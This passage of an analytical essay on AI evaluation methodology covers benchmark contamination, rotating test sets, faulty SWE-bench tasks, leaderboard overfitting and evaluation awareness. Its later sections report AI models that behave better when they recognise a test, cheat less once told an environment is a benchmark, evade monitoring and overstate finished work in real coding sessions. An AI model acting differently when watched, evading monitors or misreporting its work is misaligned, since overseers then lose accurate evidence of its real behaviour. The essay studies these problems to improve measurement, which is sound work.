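Adding a constant to the old scores would not repair the series, because the size of the correction depends on the model. In the main set, Tiers 1–3, 43% of the problems had errors. If no model could get credit for a faulty problem, a model that solves 70% of sound problems would have scored about 40% on the old version and need a correction of about 30 points. A model that solves 20% would have scored about 11% and need about 9 points.

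For its index, Epoch AI divides the old scores by 0.57, the highest possible score on the old version, so that this maximum counts as 100%. This is right if faulty problems never earned credit and would otherwise have been as difficult as the rest. Scoring the same models on both versions would test those assumptions. When a model has both scores, the index keeps only the new one to avoid counting nearly the same evidence twice, so only other benchmarks link the two versions in the fit.

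NAEP's 1986 reading scores fell implausibly at ages 9 and 17, so in 1988 NAEP gave the 1984 and 1986 versions of the test to randomly equivalent groups of pupils. Albert Beaton and Rebecca Zwick traced much of the fall to changes in how the test presented its questions, including their order and timing. Even unchanged questions may stop working as anchors if the rest of the test changes.

A comparison of two versions also needs enough models. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compares seven models' results on two versions of METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. On a logarithmic scale the slope between the versions was 1.21, so a doubling on the old version corresponded to a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. The 95% interval ran from 1.02 to 1.39, which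 barely excludes 1, the slope expected if the ratio between the versions were constant.

Costa calculates that seven models give 80% power only for slopes that differ from 1 by at least about 25%. Detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 models with the same spread of scores, or fewer if they were chosen to cover a wider range. An evaluator who corrects a test should therefore run both versions on weak models as well as strong ones, before companies withdraw the older models.

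## What do continuously updated benchmarks and leaderboards do in practice?

Several public benchmarks add new questions on a schedule, mainly to test models on questions that weren't in their training data. None of the five compared below divides its questions at random before first use, as a sealed reserve requires. They therefore provide better evidence about what regular replacement requires and how long maintainers keep it up than about the size of the contamination effect.

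### Five schedules

LiveBench comes closest to a rotating panel. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) describes 18 tasks in six categories, including mathematics, coding and following instructions, all with answers that a program can check. The maintainers plan to replace a sixth of the questions each month, so consecutive versions should share 83% of their questions and the whole set should be replaced in six months. The newest questions stay unpublished for a month. To limit the cost, the maintainers keep only 40 to 50 models on the leaderboard and run all of them on about 200 questions a month.

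Running older models on new questions is useful because a model whose training ended before both the old and new questions appeared can serve as a reference. Outsiders can do this too, since Inspect Evals' *LiveBench*, a ready-to-run version of the benchmark, lets them choose questions by release date. But the maintainers retire the oldest and easiest tasks first, which lowers every model's score even if no model has changed. They also add new kinds of task. The first update added 50 spatial reasoning questions and 40 coding questions. A score gap between old and new questions would therefore reflect differences in difficulty and subject as well as contamination, and the maintenance plan includes no estimate of contamination.

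LiveBench has been updated more slowly than planned. White and colleagues' revised paper includes models from November 2024 but reports only two updates since June of that year. At that rate, a full turnover would take at least 15 months. SourcePulse's *LiveBench by LiveBench*, an undated project summary, dates the latest public questions to 25 November 2024, though it also shows that developers were still changing the code.

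LiveCodeBench is a collection of programming-contest problems that adds new problems but never removes old ones. According to systems-analysis.ru's *LiveCodeBench*, it grew from 400 problems in its first release to 1,055 in its sixth, of which 83% were already in the fifth. To avoid problems a model may have seen in training, evaluators test it only on those published after its training cutoff. This works only while new problems keep arriving. In July 2026 the newest problems dated from April 2025, so there were none left for a model with a later cutoff. Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* (2026) no longer covers new models because scores have saturated, with Claude Fable 5.1 in first place at 90.5%. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the test among its legacy evaluations.

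SWE-rebench is still adding tasks, which are collected automatically from GitHub and require a model to fix a real reported issue. Its maintainers run every model five times with the same prompts and agent software (*SWE-rebench*, 2025). The leaderboard marks any result that includes issues older than the model's release, which is a simple form of exposure clock. This cutoff is cautious because training normally ends before release. The mark indicates possible exposure but doesn't estimate how much exposure raised the score.

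The need for fresh tasks limits how many SWE-rebench can offer at a time. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* reports an update of 110 tasks covering March, April and part of May 2026, and a move from small monthly batches to larger ones. If a model solves half the tasks, the standard error of its score can be as high as 4.8 percentage points with 110 tasks, or 7.9 with a monthly batch of 40. Running each model five times reduces the random variation from individual attempts but not from the selection of tasks. The collection had 860 tasks in June, according to Andriushchenko (2026), so the new batch was equivalent to about an eighth of it.

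*Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) replaces all its test items at each update with passages of newly published text, such as news, fiction, scientific papers and code. The score is the *compression rate*, the size of a passage when encoded using the model's predictions, as a percentage of its original size. Better predictions lower the rate because the passage can be encoded in fewer bits. Tan and colleagues ran 80 models on 7,000 passages from July 2026. Gemma-4-31B had a rate of 6.00%, compared with 6.79% for the much older Llama 3.1 8B.

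With no overlap between rounds, a change in one model's rate might mean only that the new passages are easier to predict. Running old and new models on the same passages avoids this problem for comparisons between models. Nobody has to write questions or answers, but the method requires access to a model's word probabilities and can't measure how a model behaves towards users. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that recent publication alone doesn't prove that a text is uncontaminated.

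*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) uses obscure programming languages to make training for the test less attractive. Sharma and Chopra wrote 80 problems and asked models to solve them in five deliberately awkward languages, including one in which only spaces, tabs and line breaks count. The best models they tested solved all 80 in Python, but no more than 9 in any of the five languages. Sharma and Chopra argue that developers have no commercial reason to train on such languages, though that could change if the benchmark became popular enough to make a high score valuable. The test cases are already public, so even replacing all of them every six months would give developers half a year to train on each set.

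| Benchmark | What happens at an update | Protection against exposure | Newest known items |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | Replaces a sixth, if on plan | Newest questions private for a month | November 2024 (public) |
| LiveCodeBench | Adds problems, removes none | Users select problems by date | April 2025 |
| SWE-rebench | Adds a dated batch | Marks issues older than the model | May 2026 |
| Uncheatable Eval | Replaces everything | Uses only new text | July 2026 |
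| EsoLang-Bench | Original set still in use | Little reason to train on the languages | 2026 |

A small change would let a benchmark like LiveBench estimate contamination. The maintainers could write the questions for two updates together, split them at random, and hold one half back until the second update. They could then compare new models' scores on the already published half and the new half, without increasing the total number of questions. This would work less well for questions based on recent news or papers, because models could learn from the source material before the second half was released.

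### The cost of a fixed suite

SWE-bench Verified shows what can happen when tasks aren't replaced. As in SWE-rebench, a model receives a GitHub issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and passes if its changes satisfy tests it can't see. In 2024 OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks from an earlier version and kept 500. AI companies then reported scores on those 500 for about 18 months.

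Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two problems, one of which was faulty tasks. Engineers audited 138 tasks that the model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 tasks, the tests required particular implementation details, such as an exact function name that didn't appear in the issue. In another 26, the tests checked for features not requested in the issue.

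OpenAI audited only tasks that a model tended to fail, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole suite. The 82 faulty tasks it found are 16.4% of the suite's 500 tasks, and there may be more among those it didn't audit.

Contamination was the other problem. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task, using up to 15 turns to draw out anything they remembered. All three sometimes reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Like the recited GSM8K problems, these answers prove exposure but do not measure its effect on scores.

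Faults of this kind lower scores, while contamination raises them, so the two effects can partly cancel out. Faulty tasks can also reveal contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting that the issue did not clearly ask for, and the model recalled in its written reasoning roughly which version of the software had introduced it. Passing a task like this is stronger evidence of contamination than passing a fair one.

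Even without contamination, faulty tasks matter more as models improve. If a model fails all 82 faulty tasks, they make up about a third of its failures when it scores 50% and 86% when it scores 80.9%. At the higher score, further gains are more likely to come from knowing or guessing what the faulty tests require than from better programming.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended the newer SWE-bench Pro. The leading models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported a similar audit of SWE-bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken (27.4% of the suite). Experienced engineers, five per task, judged 249 tasks broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about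 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

A model that passed every sound task and no broken ones would therefore score about 70%, so the 80.3% score must include passes on at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of the broken tasks had lenient tests that accepted incomplete fixes. The engineers named this as the most common problem in 9.4% of the suite. In other cases, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or already known it.

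Replacing tasks regularly would have limited the contamination but not prevented the faults. The faults in SWE-bench Verified got past three reviewers per task, and a benchmark that adds a hundred tasks every few months has less time for review. SWE-rebench warns that some of its automatically collected tasks may be unsolvable or badly described. Replacement limits how long a faulty task stays in use, and AI agents are making checks cheaper. In the Pro audit, the agents found the same broad types of fault as the engineers but identified fewer broken tasks.

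### What a secret test still gives away

Keeping the tasks private might seem to make replacement unnecessary. But even if no item ever leaks, developers can learn from the scores.

Suppose a developer builds 27 versions of an assistant, all with a true flattery rate of 20%, and learns each one's rate on the same 800 secret scenarios. If the versions' scores correlate at 0.5, the best version will show a rate of about 18% by luck. On new scenarios, its rate would be back at 20%. Testing 1,000 versions would increase this apparent drop only from 2.0 points to 3.2.

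The damage can grow much faster if the developer uses each score to design the next submission. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described an extreme case in 2015. An attacker submits random lists of answers to a yes-or-no test, reverses every list that scores below 50%, and combines them all by majority vote. With $k$ lists and $n$ questions, the combined list has an expected score of about

$$\Phi\!\left(0.8\sqrt{k/n}\right)$$

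where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. On 800 questions, 100 random lists produce a score of 61%, and 1,000 produce 81%. On new questions, the combined list would still be right only half the time. AI developers normally submit models and not lists of answers, so this is a worst case.

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the *Ladder*, reveals a new score only if a submission beats the same competitor's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. The possible error then grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, although for a suite of 800 items the mathematical guarantee still allows errors of well over ten points. A behaviour evaluation couldn't use the Ladder for its published series because the Ladder would hide any deterioration. Evaluators could use it for private feedback during development, then publish the released model's rate in full.

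Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a related method in the same year, the *reusable holdout*. An analyst works with one dataset and checks each finding against a hidden one. If the two results are close, the method returns only the result from the first dataset, which reveals almost nothing about the hidden data. If they differ, it returns the hidden result with random noise added, and it can do this only a limited number of times. In a simulation where the data contained no real pattern, ordinary reuse of the hidden set made a worthless classifier look more than 60% accurate, while the new method kept the reported figure near the true 50%. A flattery test could work the same way if the evaluators randomly divided its scenarios between a public suite and a secret one.

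Experience on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions, is more reassuring than these extreme cases. Kaggle typically splits each hidden test set into one part that supplies the live leaderboard scores and another that decides the final ranking. In 2019 Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared the two scores in 120 competitions and found little evidence that competitors had substantially overfitted to the live part, despite many submissions. The larger gaps were mostly in competitions with small test sets or non-random splits. Where the split was random, this is stronger evidence than the ImageNet copy could provide, because neither part is systematically harder.

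Kaggle's competitors have good reason not to overfit, however, because prizes depend on the part of the test that gives them no feedback. AI developers benefit from the published score. Evaluators could create a similar incentive by giving feedback on one set of rotation groups and publishing the released model's rate on a group that none of its earlier versions had been tested on.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

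Chatbot Arena replaces its items faster than any of these benchmarks, because its users write new prompts every day. No developer can memorise tomorrow's prompts. But the prompts come from a fairly stable population of users, so a developer can still tune a model to their tastes. (The people who vote also change over time.)

*The Leaderboard Illusion* argued that Arena's rules gave some companies much more opportunity to do this. It counted Meta's 27 private variants and estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models combined. The researchers also entered two identical copies of one of their own models, and the ratings differed by 17 points. On Arena's scale, a 17-point lead means winning about 52% of decided votes. Someone who could enter many variants and publish only the best would therefore gain some points from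 luck alone.

Arena disputed many of the figures. It said it publishes a score only for the model that a company releases, so companies can't simply report the highest score they got in private testing. It also objected to a simulation of the benefits of choosing the best variant, because the simulation treated differences between variants as luck. In Arena's analogy, basketball's best three-point shooter has a higher percentage than the average player because he is a better shooter.

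This is a good objection to the simulation, but it doesn't settle the matter. If Arena calculates the released model's rating only from votes cast after the private testing, the advantage from luck disappears, but the advantage from choosing the variant Arena's voters like best remains. That variant may really be better, or it may only suit the people and prompts on Arena. Llama 4 suggests that the difference between variants can be large. Meta entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, which ranked second, while the version it released for download was later ranked about 32nd.

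New items remove the benefit of having seen particular questions, but developers can still gain from practising on the same population. This is sometimes desirable in a behaviour evaluation, since training an assistant not to flatter ordinary users makes it better. Either way, evaluators should publish how many versions each developer tested, because readers can't judge a best score without knowing how many attempts it came from.

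### Is hiding a test enough to keep it useful?

One study of how benchmarks age appears at first to count against secrecy. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 language benchmarks and concluded that expert curation makes a benchmark more resistant to saturation, while hiding the test data does not. They call a benchmark saturated when the leading models' scores are close to its apparent ceiling and too similar to tell apart. Their index is

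$$S=e^{-R^2},\qquad R=\frac{s_1-s_5}{\text{SE}}$$

where $s_1$ and $s_5$ are the best and fifth-best scores and SE is the standard error of the difference between them. An index near 1 means that chance could easily explain the gap. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, with an index of at least 0.7.

The exact number depends on a debatable choice. To stop a few very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error as if a test with $n$ items had only $\sqrt{n}$. Suppose the best model scores 90% on a test of 800 items and the fifth-best scores 88%. The index is then 0.94, among the highest. Using all 800 items in the formula gives 0.20, which counts as low. When they switched to the full number of items, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, out of five, although their order changed much less.

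The evidence on secrecy is also thin, because only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. If private and public benchmarks were equally likely to be saturated, there would be about a 7% chance that none of the four private ones was saturated. So even that result would not have been statistically significant at the usual 5% level in a simple comparison of saturation rates.

Benchmarks made by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, and a few, such as ARC-AGI, had stayed useful for a long time. But this is weak evidence for expert curation, because benchmarks with different kinds of curation differed significantly in age, and Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effects of curation and age. When they analysed all the factors together, age and the number of items had the most consistent links with saturation. The link with the number of items is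 partly built into the index, since a larger test has a smaller standard error.

A test is saturated when it no longer separates the leading models, and contaminated when exposure to its items has changed their scores. If every assistant really stopped flattering, a flattery test would be saturated even if it were uncontaminated. If only one developer had trained on the scenarios, its assistant might pull ahead, and the contaminated test would look less saturated than a clean one. So if private tests were found to saturate as quickly as public ones, that would not show that privacy fails to prevent leaks.

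A saturated ability test needs harder questions to rank the leading models, but a saturated behaviour test may still be worth running unchanged, because it can detect a behaviour that returns in a later model. Akhtar and colleagues recommend regular updates and rotating hidden subsets, but they used single snapshots of leaderboards and didn't test whether rotation works.

Private tests have become common, but they get replaced too. Five of the nine tests in Artificial Analysis' current index are private, and they account for 60% of its weight. Two of those five, FrontierCode and CritPt, are new versions of tests now on its legacy list.

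### Private questions, public methods

Secrecy also makes a test harder to trust. A company that sells services to AI developers might design a private benchmark in a way that favours its clients, and outsiders would have trouble noticing. Truong and colleagues, at Stanford and other universities, propose keeping a benchmark's content private but publishing its design. The content includes the questions, answer keys and marking rules. The design is what the benchmark is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so.

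The organisation behind the SAT keeps its current questions secret but publishes test specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. NIST, the US standards agency, tests face-recognition systems on images that developers never see. It often keeps the images secret even after the test is over, but it publishes detailed results.

Truong and colleagues also draw on economic models of people who try to score well under known rules. In one model, the person setting the rules announces two possible ways of weighting several measures and chooses between them at random. The people being assessed then have to spread their effort across all the measures instead of concentrating on the easiest. In other models, openness can be better than secrecy when the effort people put into a test leads to real improvement.

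The team running the flattery test could follow this approach by publishing its definition of flattery, the population of scenarios, how it randomly divided them into groups, and the replacement schedule. It would keep each group's scenarios and pass criteria private until it retired that group, then publish them. Before the first wave, it could also publish a cryptographic hash of each group, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the scenarios. Outsiders could then check that the team had not rewritten its reserve scenarios after seeing the results.

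The published design would still help developers write similar scenarios to train on, and replacing the scenarios would not reveal this.

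## Does replacing scenarios work when a model can recognise the kind of test?

Replacing a scenario ends a model's exposure to that scenario, but not its exposure to the *type of test*. Exposure to the type of test means any influence that the scenarios' shared features, such as their style, their subject or the behaviour they try to draw out, have on the model or its developer. The developer may have trained on similar scenarios, as Kutasov and colleagues did with blackmail scenarios. Or the model may have learned to recognise such tests, and may treat them differently from ordinary requests.

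The earlier formulas used $\theta$ for the assistant's flattery rate over a population of test scenarios. Let $\theta^{*}$ be its rate in comparable conversations with real users, and let $T=\theta-\theta^{*}$ be the effect of the type of test. The fresh score $F$ and the exposed score $X$ then satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}[F]=\theta^{*}+T,\qquad \mathbb{E}[X]=\theta^{*}+T+C,\qquad \mathbb{E}[X-F]=C$$

and $T$ cancels out of the exposed-minus-fresh gap. Suppose the assistant flatters real users 20% of the time, but only 12% of the time in anything that resembles the suite. If no scenario has leaked, the fresh and exposed groups both show 12%. The gap is zero and both scores are 8 points too low. Replacing all 800 scenarios with new ones in the same style would give 12% again. A reference model doesn't help either, because its correction is also a gap between two sets of test scenarios.

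A constant $T$ would at least cancel out of a trend. But $T$ belongs to a particular model as well as to the suite, so each new release can change it, and the month-to-month difference gains a term:

$$\Delta Y=\Delta\theta^{*}+\Delta T+\Delta S+\Delta C+\Delta J$$

### Scenarios from a generator

If new scenarios are cheap, an evaluator can replace them as often as necessary. Anthropic gave contamination as one reason for building Bloom, an open-source tool that writes new scenarios for every run. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe four stages:

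1. *Understanding*: an AI model reads a description of the behaviour, with any example transcripts, and writes an account of how the behaviour arises and why it matters.
2. *Ideation*: a model invents scenarios, each with a situation, a simulated user and standing instructions for the tested model.
3. *Rollout*: a model plays the user and any software tools, adapting to the replies, until it draws out the behaviour or runs out of turns.
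4. *Judgment*: an AI judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. The main result is the share that score 7 or more.

A configuration file called the *seed* sets the description, the examples, the model used at each stage and the other options. (This is not the seed of a random-number generator.) The same seed produces different scenarios on each run. In survey terms, the seed and the models it names define a population, and each run draws a new sample from it.

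Gupta and colleagues tested whether Bloom detects real differences by instructing models to show ten odd traits and comparing them with the same models without the instructions. Bloom distinguished the two for nine of the traits. For the tenth, self-promotion, the ordinary model promoted itself about as often. The rate of one trait, defending objects, was near zero in the ordinary model and about 70% in the instructed one.

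Differences that large are easy to detect. At a true rate of 20%, a suite of 100 rollouts has a standard error of 4 points, so comparing two such suites would not reliably distinguish 24% from 20%. The experiment also provides no information about $T$, because a model instructed to show a trait will presumably show it whether or not it recognises a test.

For waves to be comparable, the evaluator has to hold the whole generator fixed, because some of its settings have surprisingly large effects. When Gupta and colleagues had different models write questions for a test of political bias, GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral ones, while Grok 4 wrote more with a Democratic slant than any other model. Giving the question-writing model web search also made the questions more neutral. In another experiment, they changed only the model that played the user and kept the scenarios the same. With GPT-5 as the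 user, a trait called "increasing pep" raised the average score by about 1 point on the 10-point scale, compared with about 6 points for the other models. A team that upgrades its simulated user between waves could therefore see a large change in scores even if the assistant is the same.

As with contamination, rankings are more stable than rates. In a test of whether models favour themselves when making choices, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased of four models under every configuration tried, although the rates of bias changed.

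Counting scenarios can also overstate how precise a suite's average is. With Bloom's diversity setting at 0.2, a suite of 50 consists of ten basic scenarios in five versions each. If scores on versions of the same scenario correlate at 0.5, the variance of the suite's average is $1+4\times0.5=3$ times that of 50 unrelated scenarios, so the average is only about as precise as one from 17 unrelated scenarios.

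Each wave needs new situations, names and wording, because the tested model could have been exposed to the earlier ones. A generator does this well. It could also produce a large sealed reserve of scenarios at once, before a provider updates or withdraws the model that writes them.

A fixed generator is likely to have a fixed style, because the settings that keep the population of scenarios the same also keep the type of test the same. After a year of monthly runs, a developer's logs would hold thousands of examples of that type. Changing the generator would change the style but would also cause a break in the series. Evaluators can measure how far the old and new populations differ by running both generators on the same models for one wave, though this doesn't show which population is closer to real use.

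### Making tests more realistic

Evaluators can also try to make the tests harder to recognise. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes changes to Petri, a related tool in which an AI auditor explores a model's behaviour by following short written instructions called seeds. Anthropic added 70 seeds, for a total of 181, and rewrote many old ones with more concrete background. It also added a realism classifier, a model that checks the auditor's messages before the tested model receives them and sends implausible ones back to be rewritten.

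On Claude models, the new wording and the classifier together cut the rate of evaluation awareness by a median of 47%. The wording alone cut it by 22% and the classifier alone by 37%. After a 47% cut, a model that had mentioned being tested in 40% of transcripts would still do so in about 21%. Anthropic targeted awareness that models stated outright, and had no concrete evidence of how much the changes reduced unstated awareness.

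As a side effect of the changes, several models took less unprompted initiative. Anthropic read the transcripts and found that this was likely because the opportunities for misconduct now came later and amid more mundane material, so some models missed them. Someone reading only the scores might have concluded that the models had become more restrained. A realism upgrade therefore changes the population of scenarios, as a change of generator does, and needs the same side-by-side run. Adding seeds needs one too, because Petri's absolute scores depend on a largely arbitrary mix of seeds, as Anthropic notes.

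Making scenarios more realistic also has limits. Anthropic distinguishes cues in the environment, such as a simulated user who behaves oddly, from cues in the task itself, such as giving the model unusual authority or access to secrets. An evaluator can remove the environmental cues, but the task cues are often necessary to draw out the behaviour being tested. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, which studied open models in scenarios about misconduct by AI agents, found that the plausibility of the task, not the realism of the scenario, drove awareness. If that holds for other models, adding realistic details will do little to disguise tests of rare and dramatic misbehaviour. A flattery test should be harder to recognise, because people ask for opinions on their business plans every day.

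### How often does recognition matter?

Anthropic has published figures on how often its models act on a belief that they are being tested. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect the belief to a concrete choice. On the discussion site LessWrong, cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, takes the following shares from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2:

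| Model | Audit transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

The main criticism is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness changed the behaviour, in either direction or size. Without one, the shares are compatible with a wide range of misconduct rates. Suppose an audit finds misconduct in 5% of the transcripts where awareness made no difference, which are 57% of the total. Those contribute about 3 percentage points to the overall rate. Without awareness, anywhere from none to all of the other 43% might have contained misconduct, so the rate for an unaware model could be anywhere from 3% to 46%. Das and colleagues calculated bounds in the same way for a panel, where the people who had left correspond to the 43% here.

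The rise from 36% to 43% could distort a comparison between models even if awareness always had the same effect. If awareness lowered the chance of misconduct by 20 percentage points wherever it mattered, $T$ would be −7.2 points for the first model and −8.6 for the second, so the second would falsely appear to have improved by 1.4 points. The shares may also be too low, because Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than the company believes.

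A small experiment suggests that the effect can change much more than this between releases. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a programming environment that tempts models to cheat, and added one line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it. For Fable 5.2 the rates were 34% and 7%. The newer model improved by 23 points without the line and 46 points with it, so an evaluator who ran only the version with the line would have reported twice as much progress. The size of the effect may not replicate elsewhere, because the work took a couple of days, covers a single environment, and used a line that peralice chose because it had looked the most telling in an earlier round.

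### The bias can run either way

Some evidence suggests that models behave better when they think they are being tested. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that covert harmful behaviour increased when this awareness was removed and decreased when it was added.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study from OpenAI, examines how agents respond when they meet a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during a long task. It compares how often they responded well in evaluations and in comparable situations in actual use. All six models did worse in the evaluations, so a published score from these tests would make the models look less safe than they were in actual use.

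The comparison with actual use depends on how well the situations matched, because tasks were not randomly assigned to evaluation or production. A second experiment avoids this problem by changing only what the model is told. Telling the model that it was being evaluated did not significantly change its success rate. Telling it what the evaluation was for changed the rate substantially, and a correct objective had the opposite effect to an incorrect one. The gaps between evaluation and production were also largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective unprompted.

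*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports a similar result for Qwen3-32B, an open model, on a set of safety prompts. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated the prompt as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when its reasoning treated the prompt as a test of its boundaries. This is only a correlation between the model's reasoning and its compliance, but it is in the same direction as the result of OpenAI's experiment.

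These results make $T$ look like a sum over the model's guesses about the test:

$$T=\sum_k s_k\,d_k$$

where $s_k$ is the share of scenarios in which the model makes guess $k$, and $d_k$ is how far that guess shifts the rate. Suppose the assistant takes 30% of the flattery scenarios for a test of honesty, which lowers its flattery rate there by 20 points, and 15% for a test of warmth, which raises it by 20. Then $T$ is −6 + 3 = −3 points. If the next release makes the same guesses with the shares swapped, $T$ is +3, and the measured rate rises by 6 points although no real user would notice a difference. The sum is a derivation from the pattern in these studies, and nobody has measured its terms for flattery.

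The flattery team could measure how sensitive its assistant is to being told the test's objective by running every scenario twice, once as written and once with a sentence stating the objective. If the two replies to a scenario correlate at 0.6, the difference between the two rates has a standard error of only about 1.3 points with 800 scenarios. A large shift would suggest that the score depends on what the model believes about the test. No shift would be harder to interpret, since the model may have already guessed the objective. The same ambiguity applies to OpenAI's finding that just telling the model it was being tested made no difference.

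### Real conversations as an outside refreshment sample

No comparison among test scenarios can measure $T$, so the evaluators need a sample from outside the test. The obvious source is real use, such as the de-identified conversations that Williams and colleagues replayed with a new model. A judge can score the new replies by the suite's standard. If $D$ is the flattery rate in this sample, $F-D$ estimates $T$, much as a refreshment sample shows what has happened to an old panel. With 100 fresh scenarios and 1,000 conversations, both with rates near 20%, the standard error is 4.2 percentage points, nearly all of it from the fresh scenarios.

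The estimate is only right if the two samples contain the same kinds of case. Suppose half the suite concerns business plans and half personal relationships, and the assistant flatters in 30% of the first and 10% of the second, in tests and real use alike. The suite shows 20%. If only a tenth of the real conversations concern business plans, real use shows 12%, and the raw gap of 8 points has nothing to do with recognising tests. Reweighting the suite to the real mix gives

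$$0.1\times30\%+0.9\times10\%=12\%$$

and the gap disappears. But this corrects only for differences that the evaluators have thought to record. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* treats mismatch as a problem separate from awareness: a model may take a cybersecurity test for real work and still act differently in the job it is eventually given, because the test modelled another job. $F-D$ contains both problems and can't separate them. For correcting a published rate that hardly matters, though it matters a good deal to anyone trying to fix the test.

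Privacy is the larger obstacle for outsiders, since companies usually cannot share their users' conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried a public substitute called WildChat. It contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, which users agreed to make public in return for free access to a chatbot. Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations, counted 19 kinds of bad behaviour, and compared the rates with those in OpenAI's own traffic.

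The WildChat rates were wrong by a factor of about 3.6 on average, and 95% were within a factor of 11. That is accurate enough to tell common failures from rare ones, because the true rates ranged over four orders of magnitude, but too imprecise for a monthly series, where a fall from 24% to 20% is a factor of only 1.2. When the judge couldn't see the models' private reasoning, as would usually be the case for an outside evaluator, the average error rose only to a factor of 4.0.

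The errors were about 37 times as large for six behaviours associated with agents, such as misreporting finished work. Most WildChat conversations are short and involve no tools. WildChat is like an old fixed panel because it represents the people who used chatbots in 2023 and has been public long enough for developers to have trained on it.

Sheahan and Carroll also had a judge look for any misaligned behaviour in replies to WildChat prompts, and compared the results with published Petri scores. The rankings of the 11 models in both were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.97. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that ordinary chats may provide evidence about serious misconduct, or that Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect ordinary failures, but they don't know which. Matching rankings do not rule out a large $T$.

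Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding-agent sessions from a public dataset and from the research group Transluce's own work. Severe cases of evading monitoring and of overstating success each appeared in around 2% of sessions, or roughly 170 times. A sample of 800 sessions would contain about 16 of each, too few to track from month to month. Rarer behaviours need far larger samples. A behaviour with a true rate of 3 in 100,000 has a 5% chance of not appearing in 100,000 conversations. The people who share their sessions are volunteers who choose which model to use for which job, so comparisons between models on such data also reflect differences in users and jobs.

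Sampling real use therefore suits common behaviours, for which a modest occasional sample could show whether $T$ is drifting. Rare behaviours still need constructed tests, and improving results on these may also improve behaviour in real use. OpenAI built evaluations for long-running agents from incidents it had observed, and reports that better results on them led to safer behaviour in production.

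### Keeping descriptions of tests out of training data

Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, argues that developers should reduce potentially dangerous models' exposure to the type of test by filtering descriptions of specific evaluations, training environments and oversight methods out of their initial training text. Cam, who works on the idea with colleagues at the research group Geodesic, thinks it is technically feasible but says that the case for it relies heavily on intuition and conceptual argument, and that experiments are under way. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* also lists limiting such information as a remedy.

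When evaluators publish their designs, as Truong and colleagues recommend, the next generation of models can learn about them too. Filtering the designs out of training data would help measurement by keeping them from models while still letting people read them. But every developer would have to cooperate, and an outside evaluator could not easily verify that they had.

Filtering descriptions of tests out of the initial training text may not achieve much. A model can find a task implausible without having read about the test. It can also learn about tests by going through them in later stages of training, which the filter would not affect. Hobbhahn reports test awareness of 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% in experimental models trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives scores. Those are different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause,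 but it gives some reason to suspect that practice, as well as reading, contributes to awareness.

Filtering could make the bias worse. If OpenAI's result generalises, the bias comes more from misjudging a test's purpose than from knowing that a test is under way. A model that knew less about evaluations might still suspect it was being tested, and misjudge the purpose more often.

A developer could settle this by training two small models on the same data, except that only one model's data would include the descriptions of tests, and running both on the same fresh scenarios and the same sample of real conversations. The difference between the two models' values of $F-D$ would be the effect of the filter on $T$. Any mismatch in the case mix would largely cancel, since both models face the same cases. Without such a comparison, the first filtered release would cause a break in every behaviour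 series, and nobody could tell how much of the change was real.

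## How do standing panels of judges change, and how can they be renewed?

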